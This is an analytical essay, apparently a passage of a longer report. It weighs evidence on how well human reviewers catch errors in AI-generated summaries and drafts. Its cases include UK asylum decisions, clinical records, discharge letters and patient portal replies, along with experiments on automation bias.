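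Tuckett's survey suggests that the search tool was less helpful in daily use than the pilot implied. Of the 137 caseworkers who gave a view, 40% agreed that the AI tools they had used improved their productivity and 28% disagreed, but the question covered all AI tools, including unapproved ones. Tuckett also found that some staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT improperly in interviews and decision letters.

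#### Objections and the government's reply

The search tool reached all decision-making offices by July 2025, and the summary tool went live on 27 April 2026. Open Rights Group, a digital-rights campaign, wants both tools suspended. In its briefing *AI in Asylum Decisions*, Alsherif and Deen (2026) complain that applicants don't know the ministry is using AI in their case and can't see or correct the summary of their own interview. The ministry has refused to disclose the summary tool's prompt. It says it completed the required equality assessments, but it hasn't published them.

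Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) adds that summaries may be less reliable for people whose first language isn't English. Lawyers hired by the group also concluded that the tools are probably unlawful, though their opinion is not a court ruling.

The main dispute is over how effective the human check is. In *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Norris (2026) relied on the pilot figures when asked about error rates. A week later, Norris added that caseworkers cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence first. Alsherif and Deen object that the ministry doesn't require caseworkers to check the summary against the transcript, and that the summary shapes what caseworkers notice even if a person signs the decision.

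The minister's reply is hard to reconcile with the time saved. If caseworkers read the whole transcript as carefully as before, a summary should give them more to read. Some of the 23 minutes could have been saved harmlessly, by caseworkers using the summary to refresh their memory of an interview they already knew. But some could have come from reading the transcript less closely, which the pilot didn't measure. When interviewed, caseworkers denied that the summaries had influenced their decisions, but this is weak evidence because people often don't notice such influence.

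#### After the rollout

Between April and July 2026, the ministry's experts checked 203 summaries, and 22% failed an initial assessment. The experts examined 56 at a second stage, and 30 of those, or 15% of the 203, failed. These figures come from a later report by the campaign, which Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* summarised on 14 October 2026. Both failure rates are higher than the pilot's 9%, but the campaign acknowledges that it is unclear how the experts defined a failure, so the tool may not have become worse.

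The campaign also objects that 203 summaries are only about 0.3% of the cases it estimates the ministry processed in that time. A random sample of 203 would still estimate the 22% error rate to within about six percentage points, however many cases there were. But checking so few summaries does little to protect applicants, because almost all the faulty ones stay in use. In the pilot, specialists had removed the faulty summaries before they were used.

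In April, Norris said that experts were still testing the search tool, but by August another minister had confirmed that testing had stopped, according to Electronic Immigration Network.

There is also no sign yet that the minutes saved per case have sped up decisions overall. The campaign calculates that since April 2026 the monthly number of initial decisions has been about 42% lower than a year earlier, and the average wait between interview and decision has grown by 29%. Staffing, changes in priorities or the mix of cases could explain this, so it doesn't show that the tools slow anyone down.

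Replying to a further report by the campaign in late October, the ministry repeated that trained staff make the decisions and said it would publish updated results, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*. To settle the dispute, the ministry would need to compare decisions made with and without summaries, rather than publish another average of minutes saved. It would need to run the comparison as a safe simulation, include the faulty summaries, and have experts judge the decisions against the full transcripts without knowing which caseworkers had used the tool.

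## Reading patient records and answering patient messages

Nobody has published a proper comparison of asylum decisions with and without AI summaries, but physicians have taken part in a small test of that kind using heart failure patients' records. Clinicians also use language models to draft discharge letters and replies to patients. These go out under the clinician's name, and the recipient usually can't check them for mistakes against the record.

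### Learning a patient's history from a summary

A doctor reading a summary before she sees a patient has to check that its statements are true and up to date, and that it includes everything that could change what she does today. False statements can be hard to spot when most of the sentence is true. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 wrote that a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medication because the diabetes was getting worse. The doctor had increased the dose only because the patient tolerated the drug, and nobody had yet done the blood test that would show whether the diabetes was worse.

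#### Why omissions are harder to catch

A doctor can check a summary's sentence about diabetes against the entry it describes, but nothing in the summary shows that it has left out an allergy. She has to think of allergies herself and then search the record.

Even when a summary links to its sources, checking it for omissions takes far longer than checking its statements. Suppose a summary of a 300-page record makes 20 statements, each with a link. At 20 seconds per link, a doctor can check all the statements, which document reviewers would call checking precision, in under seven minutes. To check for omissions, or recall, she has to read the whole record, which takes two and a half hours at 30 seconds a page.

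Doctors notice an omission from a summary more easily when they expect the missing information. They expect a summary to mention allergies, and an empty "Allergies" heading in a template makes the gap obvious. It is harder to notice that a summary has left out a shadow on the lung that a radiologist mentioned once, three years ago, in a scan for something else, because no template has a heading for it.

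Omissions are also common. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, reviewed research on software that drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations. They report invented content in 1.47% of note sentences and omissions of 3.45% of transcript sentences. Assessors judged 44% of the inventions and 16.7% of the omissions serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Serious inventions therefore affect roughly 0.6% of note sentences, and serious omissions roughly 0.6% of transcript sentences. Because a transcript usually has many more sentences than the note, serious omissions probably outnumber serious inventions.

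#### Eight physicians and the records of heart-failure patients

Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, tested summaries that physicians could trace to their sources. A model searched a patient's earlier notes for the items on a heart-failure checklist, such as each measurement of how well the heart was pumping, and extracted them. It then combined them into a summary, with references to the original notes at the bottom.

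Eight physicians each reviewed the same eight patients and answered 19 questions about each patient's heart failure, alternating between the record alone and the record with the summary. With the summary, they answered 86.7% of the questions correctly and took 9.5 minutes per patient, compared with 88.1% and 10.3 minutes without it. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Practice affected speed more than the summary did, as physicians took 12.5 minutes on their first patient and 8.6 on their last.

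The test was small, so it is weak evidence that the summaries were safe. The published figures are consistent with anything from a gain in accuracy of about three percentage points to a loss of about five, which is roughly one extra wrong answer per patient.

Comparing results by access to the summaries is fairer than comparing them by use, because physicians presumably chose to use a summary for questions that it answered clearly. The abstract compares them by use and gives different figures, 88.0% with summaries and 86.4% without, which make the summaries look slightly helpful. Verma and colleagues also found that physicians who used the summary for more questions finished faster, but that result also depends on physicians' choice to use it.

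When physicians had the summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of questions. The share was 82.7% for questions about past heart procedures but 27.6% for questions about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug. That caution makes sense, because a summary that mentions no reason to avoid a drug doesn't prove that the record contains none.

The test couldn't measure how often a summary leads doctors to miss something unexpected, because the questions and the checklist used for the summaries were both about heart failure. A physician could have answered all 19 questions correctly without learning about a shadow on the patient's lung.

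#### Searching the record by question

*A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, by Gao, Balu and colleagues, describes a trial at Duke University of a tool that answers typed questions about a patient's record and links each claim to its source. Twenty clinicians and other staff from seven specialties each completed ten realistic tasks, five with Scout and five with the record alone. They averaged 6.0 minutes with Scout and 9.7 without it, a saving of 37.6%. Part of the reason may be that Scout can write its answer in the format the task requires, while Verma's physicians had to fill in the questionnaire themselves.

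Senior physicians scored the results for accuracy, completeness and relevance without knowing which ones came from Scout. Gao and colleagues concluded that quality was no worse with the tool, having defined "no worse" in advance as an average loss of less than half a point on a ten-point scale. That rules out a larger general decline, but an average can hide rare, serious errors. If one result in 20 lost eight points because of a missed fact, the average would fall by only 0.4. The researchers also told participants to verify their work, which people may do less carefully on a busy ward.

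#### Summaries by GPT-4 and by doctors

Human summaries also leave things out, so it matters how AI summaries compare with them. In the study by Shemtob and colleagues, seven general practitioners wrote 70 simulated patient records, each with ten consultations. GPT-4 and one of the doctors each summarised every record in about 100 words. Three other doctors from the group rated both summaries with the full record in front of them.

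The doctors' summaries scored 7.39 out of 10 on average and GPT-4's scored 7.00. Raters thought GPT-4 was less likely to omit important information, but they agreed that its summaries were free of superfluous material in only 40.5% of ratings, compared with 91.9% for the doctors'. They noted 12 inaccuracies in the doctors' summaries and 11 in GPT-4's. Nobody told the raters who had written each summary, but they guessed correctly about 90% of the time, so their opinions of AI could have influenced the scores.

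GPT-4 took a median of 16 seconds to generate a summary, while the doctors took about seven minutes to read and absorb a record before writing anything. A doctor who uses GPT-4's summary still has to read it and check whatever she intends to rely on. If she checks it against the whole record, she saves no time. The records were also much shorter than the files of several hundred pages for which a summary is most appealing, so the low rate of omissions may not hold for long files.

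### Signing a discharge or referral letter

Clinicians write discharge summaries to tell a patient's other doctors what happened in hospital and what those doctors need to do next. They write referrals to ask another clinician to take on part of the patient's care. Before signing either document, the clinician has to check the diagnosis, every change of medication, and who will follow up any outstanding test results.

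The hospital doctor who checks the letter has usually treated the patient, so she is more likely to notice an omission than a doctor reading about a stranger. The patient's own doctor, who receives the letter, lacks this advantage. If the letter doesn't mention that the hospital stopped a blood thinner, that doctor may well renew the prescription.

Outdated information is harder for the clinician signing the document to spot than invented information. A model can accurately copy a plan from Monday's notes even though the team dropped that plan on Wednesday. If the clinician follows the link to Monday's notes, the plan will appear correct.

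#### The Kyoto trial

*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised pilot in the eye department of Kyoto University Hospital. Seventeen physicians each wrote a discharge summary and then a referral for six simulated patients. Eight edited drafts by a language model, and nine wrote from scratch using the same templates. Specialists scored the quality of each letter out of 10 without knowing which group it came from. They also scored the model's unedited drafts.

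| | Written from scratch | Edited draft | Unedited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of discharge summary | 6.9 | 7.8 | 6.0 |
| Quality of referral | 6.8 | 8.0 | 5.3 |

Physicians with drafts finished discharge summaries an average of 59 seconds faster (95% confidence interval, 151 seconds faster to 32 seconds slower) and referrals an average of 53 seconds slower (7 seconds faster to 113 seconds slower). Neither difference is statistically significant. For a patient who needs both letters, the average net saving is about six seconds.

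Takayama and colleagues suggest that the drafts could save time on discharge summaries. They base this on a supplementary analysis that treats every letter as independent, although each physician wrote six of each type. One fast writer therefore counts as six separate pieces of evidence, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The same analysis gives even stronger evidence that the drafts slowed physicians down on referrals.

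They also suggest that referrals vary more than discharge summaries and fit a rigid template less well. The order of the tasks could be another reason. By the time the physicians reached the referral, they had just read the record and written about the patient. Those without a draft could write the referral from what they already knew in about three minutes, while those with a draft had to check a new text.

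The evidence on quality is better, though still limited. Edited referrals scored reliably higher than those written from scratch. Edited discharge summaries also scored higher, but in the main analysis that difference could be due to chance. Unedited drafts scored lowest overall, but about the same as the physicians' own letters on potential for harm. Only one specialist scored the letters for each patient, so nobody knows whether a second would have agreed.

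Editing improved discharge summary drafts by 1.8 points and referral drafts by 2.7. That is encouraging, but mediocre drafts may keep people alert. A physician who has to correct nearly every letter will probably read the next one carefully, but she may read less carefully once most drafts are good enough to sign unchanged.

#### Letters from a working hospital

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports a larger comparison, using 292 real patients of a Dutch hospital. Each patient had one discharge summary written by a physician and one by a language model. Clinicians who didn't know the source found the model's summaries about as correct as the physicians' but less complete. Two reviewers judged each pair. Both trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%, and they rejected nine of the model's summaries.

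The model's versions were also more concise. GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern in the study by Shemtob and colleagues, with fewer omissions but more clutter. Together, the results resemble the trade-off between recall and precision in document review, but two studies with different models and records can't establish that it applies to summaries. Still, a hospital that asks its supplier for shorter drafts should check what they omit.

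Human review clearly removes some errors. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which it reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Many of those errors were presumably wrong words, which a reader can see on the page, so the figure is a poor guide to how many omissions the same reader would catch.

### Sending a reply to a patient

Many American health systems let patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and some now have a language model draft the reply. The clinician can send the draft, edit it or ignore it, but has to check that the advice suits the patient and that the patient's message doesn't describe something urgent. When advice is right for most people with the same symptoms but wrong for this patient, the error is hard to notice because every sentence may be true.

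#### A simulation with faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues ran a simulation, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, to test whether physicians notice such mistakes. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained significant errors. One draft misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed the urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

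At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and only one physician corrected all four. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, another summary of the study, reports that physicians missed the errors in an average of two thirds of the faulty drafts. Between 35% and 45% of physicians sent each faulty draft unedited.

That last figure means that at most nine physicians sent each faulty draft unedited, while at least 13 missed its error. So at least four physicians per draft edited it but left the error in. A hospital that counts edits to measure whether clinicians check drafts would wrongly count these physicians as careful reviewers.

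The simulation only weakly supports the argument that omissions are harder to catch. Fifteen physicians missed the child's ketoacidosis, but at least 13 also missed the misspelled drug and the outdated vaccine advice, which were on the page. With 20 physicians, a difference of two means little. A false statement is easier to check than an omission, but only if the reader suspects it or routinely checks such statements.

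All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the study can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply. But so many probably wouldn't have written outdated vaccine advice without a draft. Four of the 18 drafts in the simulation were faulty. If faulty drafts are rarer in practice, clinicians might catch an even smaller share of them, just as people searching images find a smaller share of targets when targets are rare.

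#### Live use

In early pilots, clinicians did not use most of the AI-drafted replies to patient messages. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes one health system where clinicians used 12% of 21,323 drafts and another where they used 20% on average. In a third, use rose from 17.5% to 35.8% in a follow-up that added nurses.

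The drafts didn't reliably save time either. One pilot found no change in the time clinicians spent reading and answering messages. In another, physicians with drafts spent longer reading, saved no time on replying and sent longer replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that adoption was low, that clinicians had to edit nearly every draft they used, and that time savings were inconsistent. The two reviews share several authors and cover many of the same pilots, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

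Near-universal editing seems to conflict with the simulation, where over a third of physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. One likely reason is that the simulation asked physicians to work on drafts, while clinicians in live use could ignore them and write their own replies. "Near-universal" may also be too strong. In one pilot, clinicians used 17.5% of drafts, and they used 2.6% with little or no editing. If the 2.6% is a share of all drafts, clinicians made little or no change to about 15% of the drafts they used.

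Clinicians' low use of AI drafts probably protects patients somewhat, because clinicians don't pass on errors from drafts they ignore. That protection will shrink as drafts improve. The pilots mostly used GPT-4, and clinicians may well accept more drafts from newer models and become less alert as they find fewer errors. Biro and colleagues suspected that physicians in their simulation had already become less vigilant because most of the drafts were good.

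A drafted reply can also leave out a question the doctor needs to ask. When a patient writes that his stomach hurts, the doctor may need to know whether he has a fever before giving any advice. Researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 real portal conversations and found that AI drafts frequently skipped such questions and ran too long. Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that the drafts often create more editing work than they save. But the researchers measured how much the drafts differed from doctors' past replies, not how long a clinician would take to fix a draft.

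### What live studies have measured

Most evidence from live care concerns how staff feel about a tool. *The Daily Dose* (2026) describes a system that sends daily record summaries to radiation oncology staff. Staff surveyed after one month considered it usable and valuable, though some complained about inaccuracies. Such a survey can't measure safety, because staff can report only the errors they noticed. In the portal simulation, 75% of physicians considered the drafts safe, although 19 of the 20 had left at least one error in the messages they sent. Staff may also misjudge the time they save. Seven of the eight physicians in Verma's study said the summaries would save them time, although access to the summaries had produced no clear saving.

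In the pilot where message drafts did not change the time clinicians spent, clinicians still reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion, which are worthwhile benefits in themselves.

Stanford tested AI-drafted discharge summaries on a 24-bed hospital unit for ten weeks in 2025. Each morning, 11 physicians received a draft for every patient, which they could ignore (Stanford University, 2026). TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports modest time savings, less burnout and a low potential for harm. The finding on harm describes the text of the summaries and doesn't measure what happened to the patients.

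Heilmeyer, Lyssenko and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, measured letter quality more usefully, by counting the revisions that a letter needed after a senior physician had checked it. This ties the measure to mistakes that somebody wanted fixed. But clinicians chose whether to use the tool, so those who did may have differed from the others in other ways. Studies also define and count errors so differently that *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a September 2026 review, found no stable answer on any of the three subjects in its title.

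No live trial of record summaries or of drafted letters and messages seems to have reported whether clinicians' decisions or patients' outcomes got better or worse. Trials in which doctors received wrong diagnostic advice did measure decisions, but they tested a different kind of help.

The largest trial of AI summaries now under way won't fill the gap. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* compares physicians who have a summary tool from Epic, a major supplier of patient-record software, with physicians who don't. Its main outcome is self-reported workload, and its other outcomes include time, satisfaction and patients' experience of care. According to Syfrah, a site that republishes trial registrations, the trial started in February 2026 and was due to follow 284 physicians for 90 days. No results appear to be out yet. Researchers had also planned a trial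 to test whether AI-assisted discharge summaries improve care without harming patients, but Syfrah lists its pilot as withdrawn.

Trials of AI tools can measure patient outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a Kenyan trial that did so with 9,691 patients, though it tested AI advice on diagnosis and treatment, not summaries. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not significant. With failures that rare, a trial would need at least 1,100 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the failure rate, far more than a 24-bed unit can treat in ten weeks.

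## What reviewers do when the machine is wrong

Trials of AI summaries and drafts have rarely measured decisions, but several experiments with other kinds of AI advice have recorded what people decide when the advice is wrong. People mostly kept to their own correct judgement in some experiments but got most of the affected cases wrong in others.

### Why people follow wrong advice

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, where pilots divide their attention between several tasks. People with too much to do tend to neglect whatever a machine seems to be handling. According to *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*, overload, complexity and fatigue make this worse, and repetitive work is a particular risk. A contract lawyer in her sixth hour of coding emails is doing repetitive work and is probably tired.

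Overload can't be the whole explanation, because automation bias also occurs when people have only one task. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) mentions the difficulty of checking the machine's output as another possible cause. The psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, quoted in *Black Box Warning*, argue that automated cues make people less likely to put effort into finding and weighing other information. In document review, the effort of checking depends on the label. A reviewer can confirm "responsive: discusses pricing" by finding one sentence about pricing, but to confirm "not responsive" she has to read the whole document. She is therefore probably more likely to leave a wrong "not responsive" label uncorrected, which is the error that lowers recall.

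*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites research in which people who checked more made fewer commission errors, meaning they followed wrong advice less often. In other experiments, though, people accepted wrong output even after opening the information that contradicted it. A log showing that a reviewer opened a document is therefore weak evidence that she checked the machine's label against it.

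People also learn to trust a tool that is usually right. In a 2010 review that Rosbach and colleagues cite, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey describe blind trust replacing an active search for information. Some of this trust is reasonable, since a reviewer who has seen 200 correct labels in a row has good reason to expect another. But trusting the tool makes her less likely to notice its next mistake, and more accurate tools are known to increase automation bias.

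*Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues deliberately built up such trust. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced group rated 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from that early trust.

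Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one sees. A reviewer who sees the label "very relevant" may adjust too little from it, even if she doesn't accept it outright. For example, she may mark a document "borderline" when she would otherwise have rejected it.

These causes are hard to separate because they can all affect a tired reviewer who has a daily quota and a tool that is usually right. The health-care review by Goddard and colleagues also lists inexperience, overconfidence and screen design as possible influences. Rosbach and colleagues note that research has not established which of these factors matter consistently, or in which settings.

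### How much wrong advice a review can absorb

A tool can improve a review overall even if people follow many of its mistakes. Aided accuracy, the share of files that reviewers get right when they use the tool, is

A = a·r + (1 − a)·c

where a is the tool's accuracy, r is the share of files that reviewers get right when the tool is right, and c is the share they get right when the tool is wrong.

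Suppose reviewers get 85% of files right on their own, then start using a tool that is right on 92% of files. They get 98% of files right when the tool is right and 50% when it is wrong. Their accuracy with the tool is 0.92 × 0.98 + 0.08 × 0.50, or about 94%, nine points higher than without it.

In 1,000 files, the tool gets 80 wrong, and the reviewers correct 40 of those. If the 80 were no harder than average, the reviewers would have got 68 of them right without help, so using the tool led to 28 fewer correct decisions on those files. It also led to about 120 more correct decisions on the other 920. The loss would be smaller if the tool tends to fail on files that people also find hard. For example, if unaided reviewers would have got only 48 of the 80 right, the loss would be eight.

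Setting A equal to the unaided accuracy, u, and solving for the tool's accuracy gives a = (u − c) ÷ (r − c), which here is 0.35 ÷ 0.48, or about 73%. If the tool were less accurate than that, and r and c stayed the same, the reviewers would do better alone. This threshold depends heavily on c.

| Success when the tool is wrong (c) | Aided accuracy with the 92% tool | Tool accuracy below which the aid harms |
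|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92% | 83% |
| 50% | 94% | 73% |
| 75% | 96% | 43% |

Real values of c span at least this range. In the mammogram experiment, c was 20% for the least experienced radiologists. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, which puts c at about 75%. A team that borrows a value from another experiment could therefore be badly wrong about its own review.

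Reviewers also overrule correct advice, which keeps r below 100%. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject found such distrust of algorithms, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. When a tool is right on 92% of files, r applies to those files and c to the other 8%, so raising r by one point improves overall accuracy as much as raising c by 11.5 points. A manager who looks only at accuracy might therefore encourage reviewers to trust the tool more. That would be a mistake if the tool's errors include most of the important files.

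For that reason, it is better to calculate recall separately, using only the relevant documents. Then a is the tool's recall, r is the share of correctly flagged documents that reviewers keep, and c is the share of documents wrongly rejected by the tool that reviewers recover. If nobody opens the discarded documents, c is zero and the overall recall is a·r. For the litigation team, this was 0.90 × 0.80, or 72%.

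The formula also covers the case where a better tool makes reviewers less careful. If the tool were 97% accurate and r stayed at 98%, aided accuracy would be about 95% even if reviewers caught none of the tool's mistakes. The better tool would still be worth having, but the human check would no longer protect anyone whose file the tool gets wrong.

### A trial with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues, who tested whether training protects doctors from wrong advice. The 44 physicians, recruited in Pakistan in 2025, had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well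 as ordinary reference sources.

Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the others, the researchers planted errors in three of the six. Three physicians then scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each answer came from.

Physicians given the unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice containing planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. It was 18.3 points when the researchers counted only each physician's top-ranked diagnosis. A reasonable alternative earned half marks on that measure, according to the registry record on MedPath, so the score is not simply the share of cases diagnosed correctly.

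The average covers all six cases, but only three included wrong advice. If scores on the other three stayed the same, physicians lost about 28 points on the cases with wrong advice. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a service that summarises research for doctors. If only these participants were misled, they lost about 40 points on those cases. This estimate is rough, but it shows how an average across all cases can hide a large effect on some of them.

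All of the physicians had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, only that it was not enough to prevent the loss. Qazi, Ali and colleagues have since tested a different remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026).

#### Whether the machine was to blame

An obvious objection to the trial is that wrong information can mislead people whether or not it comes from a machine. A doctor may well also follow a wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter. If so, the trial measured the effect of bad advice, and calling it automation bias attributes to the machine an effect that the same advice from a person would also have had.

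The objection seems right that this trial cannot show whether wrong advice misleads physicians more when it comes from a machine than when it comes from a colleague. To find out, the researchers would need another group of physicians who receive the same wrong recommendations, word for word, but believe that a human colleague wrote them. If that group lost fewer points, the difference would be the part due to automation, and if it lost as many, the machine's advice would be no more misleading than a colleague's. Ideally, a further group would receive the correct recommendations under a colleague's name, in case physicians also make less use of a colleague's good advice.

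The trial also had no group without advice, which matters more for anyone deciding whether to use such a tool. The 14 points are the difference between the group given correct advice and the group given mixed advice, and some of that difference may be help that the second group didn't get. If the physicians in the second group would have scored 73% alone, the faulty recommendations did them no harm on average; if they would have scored 80%, the faulty recommendations lowered their average score by about seven points. In the simulation with planted errors in patient messages, every physician worked from a draft, so it had no unaided group either.

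Whether a wrong label comes from a machine or a person may not matter much to someone running a document review. If a junior lawyer's wrong label misleads the senior lawyer checking it as much as a machine's would, the team should be equally careful about showing her either label before she decides.

### From written cases to documents

Reviewers might catch a larger share of the machine's mistakes than the physicians did on the diagnostic vignettes, because the evidence needed to judge an email is usually in the email. A reviewer who doubts the label can check it by reading the text. A doctor has to compare the advice with her own medical knowledge, and if she doesn't know the disease, rereading the case won't help. Other differences between document review and diagnostic vignettes might have the opposite effect.

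On the other hand, Qazi's physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, while the reviewers in the Redgrave study spent between 1.5 and two minutes on a document. Three of the six recommendations the physicians saw were wrong, whereas a reasonably good tool may be wrong on at most one document in 12. Reviewers who see few mistakes and have little time are likely to check less. Document reviewers also work for days or weeks, so they have more time to become complacent than physicians in a 75-minute test.

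Vignette studies usually give doctors specific wrong advice, so they mostly test errors of commission, in which the doctor follows that advice. They can't measure how many relevant documents a review misses because the machine rejected them and nobody opened them.

The Los Angeles court trial, in which law students accepted some wrong recommendations despite the citations, is a closer match. Together with the medical experiments, it is good evidence that wrong advice can overturn decisions people would otherwise get right. But it doesn't justify applying the 14 points, or any other number from these studies, to a collection of emails. A team can get its own numbers by taking documents that an expert has labelled independently, splitting them by whether the tool was right, and scoring reviewers on each group. It needs plenty of documents that the tool got wrong, because an estimate of c from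 only ten would be little better than a guess.

### Estimating tumour cells against a clock

Rosbach and colleagues asked pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, sometimes under time pressure. Laboratories need this figure because genetic tests are reliable only if the sample contains enough tumour DNA. For direct DNA sequencing, a common method, the minimum is 25%. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage, the laboratory may test a sample with too little tumour and wrongly report that a mutation is absent.

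The 28 experts, most of whom had over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage in 20 images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI system that displayed its estimate and marked the cells it had detected. The system was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In both rounds, half of the images had a ten-second time limit.

With the AI, the experts' estimates came closer to the true percentage. The average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the limit. Some of this improvement could come from practice, because the round with AI always came second.

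The results look less favourable for the decision the laboratory has to make, which is whether each sample is above or below 25%. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, the expert switched to the AI's side of that line. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38. Switching therefore did slightly more harm than good, even though the estimates improved on average.

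Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% that Goddard and colleagues found in other medical fields. They divided the 38 correct answers that experts abandoned after wrong AI advice by all 560 assessments. But that total includes assessments where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so wrong advice could not have overturned a correct answer. The rate must be higher among the remaining assessments. If those made up a quarter of the total, for example, it would be 27%.

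#### Measuring the pull of the machine's answer

Anchoring doesn't need to be strong to change a decision. Researchers measure it by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance between the two starting positions:

weight of advice = (final estimate − own first estimate) ÷ (advice − own first estimate)

An expert who first estimated 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and settled on 30% has a weight of advice of 0.5. She moved only halfway to the AI's estimate but still crossed the 25% line. The same can happen with graded relevance labels if a compromise falls on the other side of the cut-off from the reviewer's first label.

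Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that moving about halfway toward advice, a weight of about 0.5, is rational when the advice is good and independent of one's own estimate. People typically give advice a weight of only about 0.3. In a statistical model of the experts' final answers, their own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's estimate had 0.44. The AI's advice also influenced the experts when it was poor, though less.

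These weights probably overstate the AI's influence. If an expert ignored the AI and estimated again, her second estimate would differ a little from her first and would still be correlated with the AI's figure, because all three numbers depend on the same image. The model would count part of that correlation as anchoring.

A second measure in the experiment has a similar problem, because it ignores the direction of change. An expert who moved from 30% to 20% when the AI said 40% would score 0.33 for reliance, although she had moved away from the advice. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge this. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how much people change their answers anyway, and how many of the 38 lost answers came from ordinary inconsistency near the 25% line.

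#### Time pressure, experience and confidence

Time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent, with 19 cases under the countdown and 19 without it. But it did seem to make the experts rely on the AI more, as the weight of the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the weight of their own fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The harmful switches also ended further from the truth under the countdown, by 27.8 points on average compared with 19.4. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes the bias more severe, but with 19 widely scattered cases in each condition, the difference could easily be chance.

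More experienced experts relied on the AI less, as in the mammogram experiment. Experts who were confident in their unaided estimates also relied on it slightly less, but those who felt confident while using it relied on it more. One likely reason is that agreeing with the AI feels like confirmation that they are right. A supervisor who rechecks only the decisions reviewers feel unsure about could therefore miss many in which they wrongly followed the AI.

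### When explanations make decisions worse

A study published in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026 gives mixed support to the common hope that a tool will be safer if it explains its answers, because users can then spot bad reasoning. Nearly 800 primary care physicians and people without medical training diagnosed skin conditions from images. They saw an AI diagnosis alone, with an explanation written by a language model, or with pictures of similar conditions.

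*When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (DHInsights, 2026) reports that written explanations raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right, more than other kinds of help did. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1% with an explanation and by 14.6% with the diagnosis alone. The explanations therefore made lay people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. They also often made people more confident in wrong answers.

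Whether explanations help overall depends on how often the tool is wrong. If the figures are percentage points, an explanation lowers accuracy by an extra 6.5 points on the cases the tool gets wrong. With a tool that is right 92% of the time, a gain of 0.6 points on the cases it gets right would offset that loss. With a tool that is right half the time, the gain would have to be 6.5 points.

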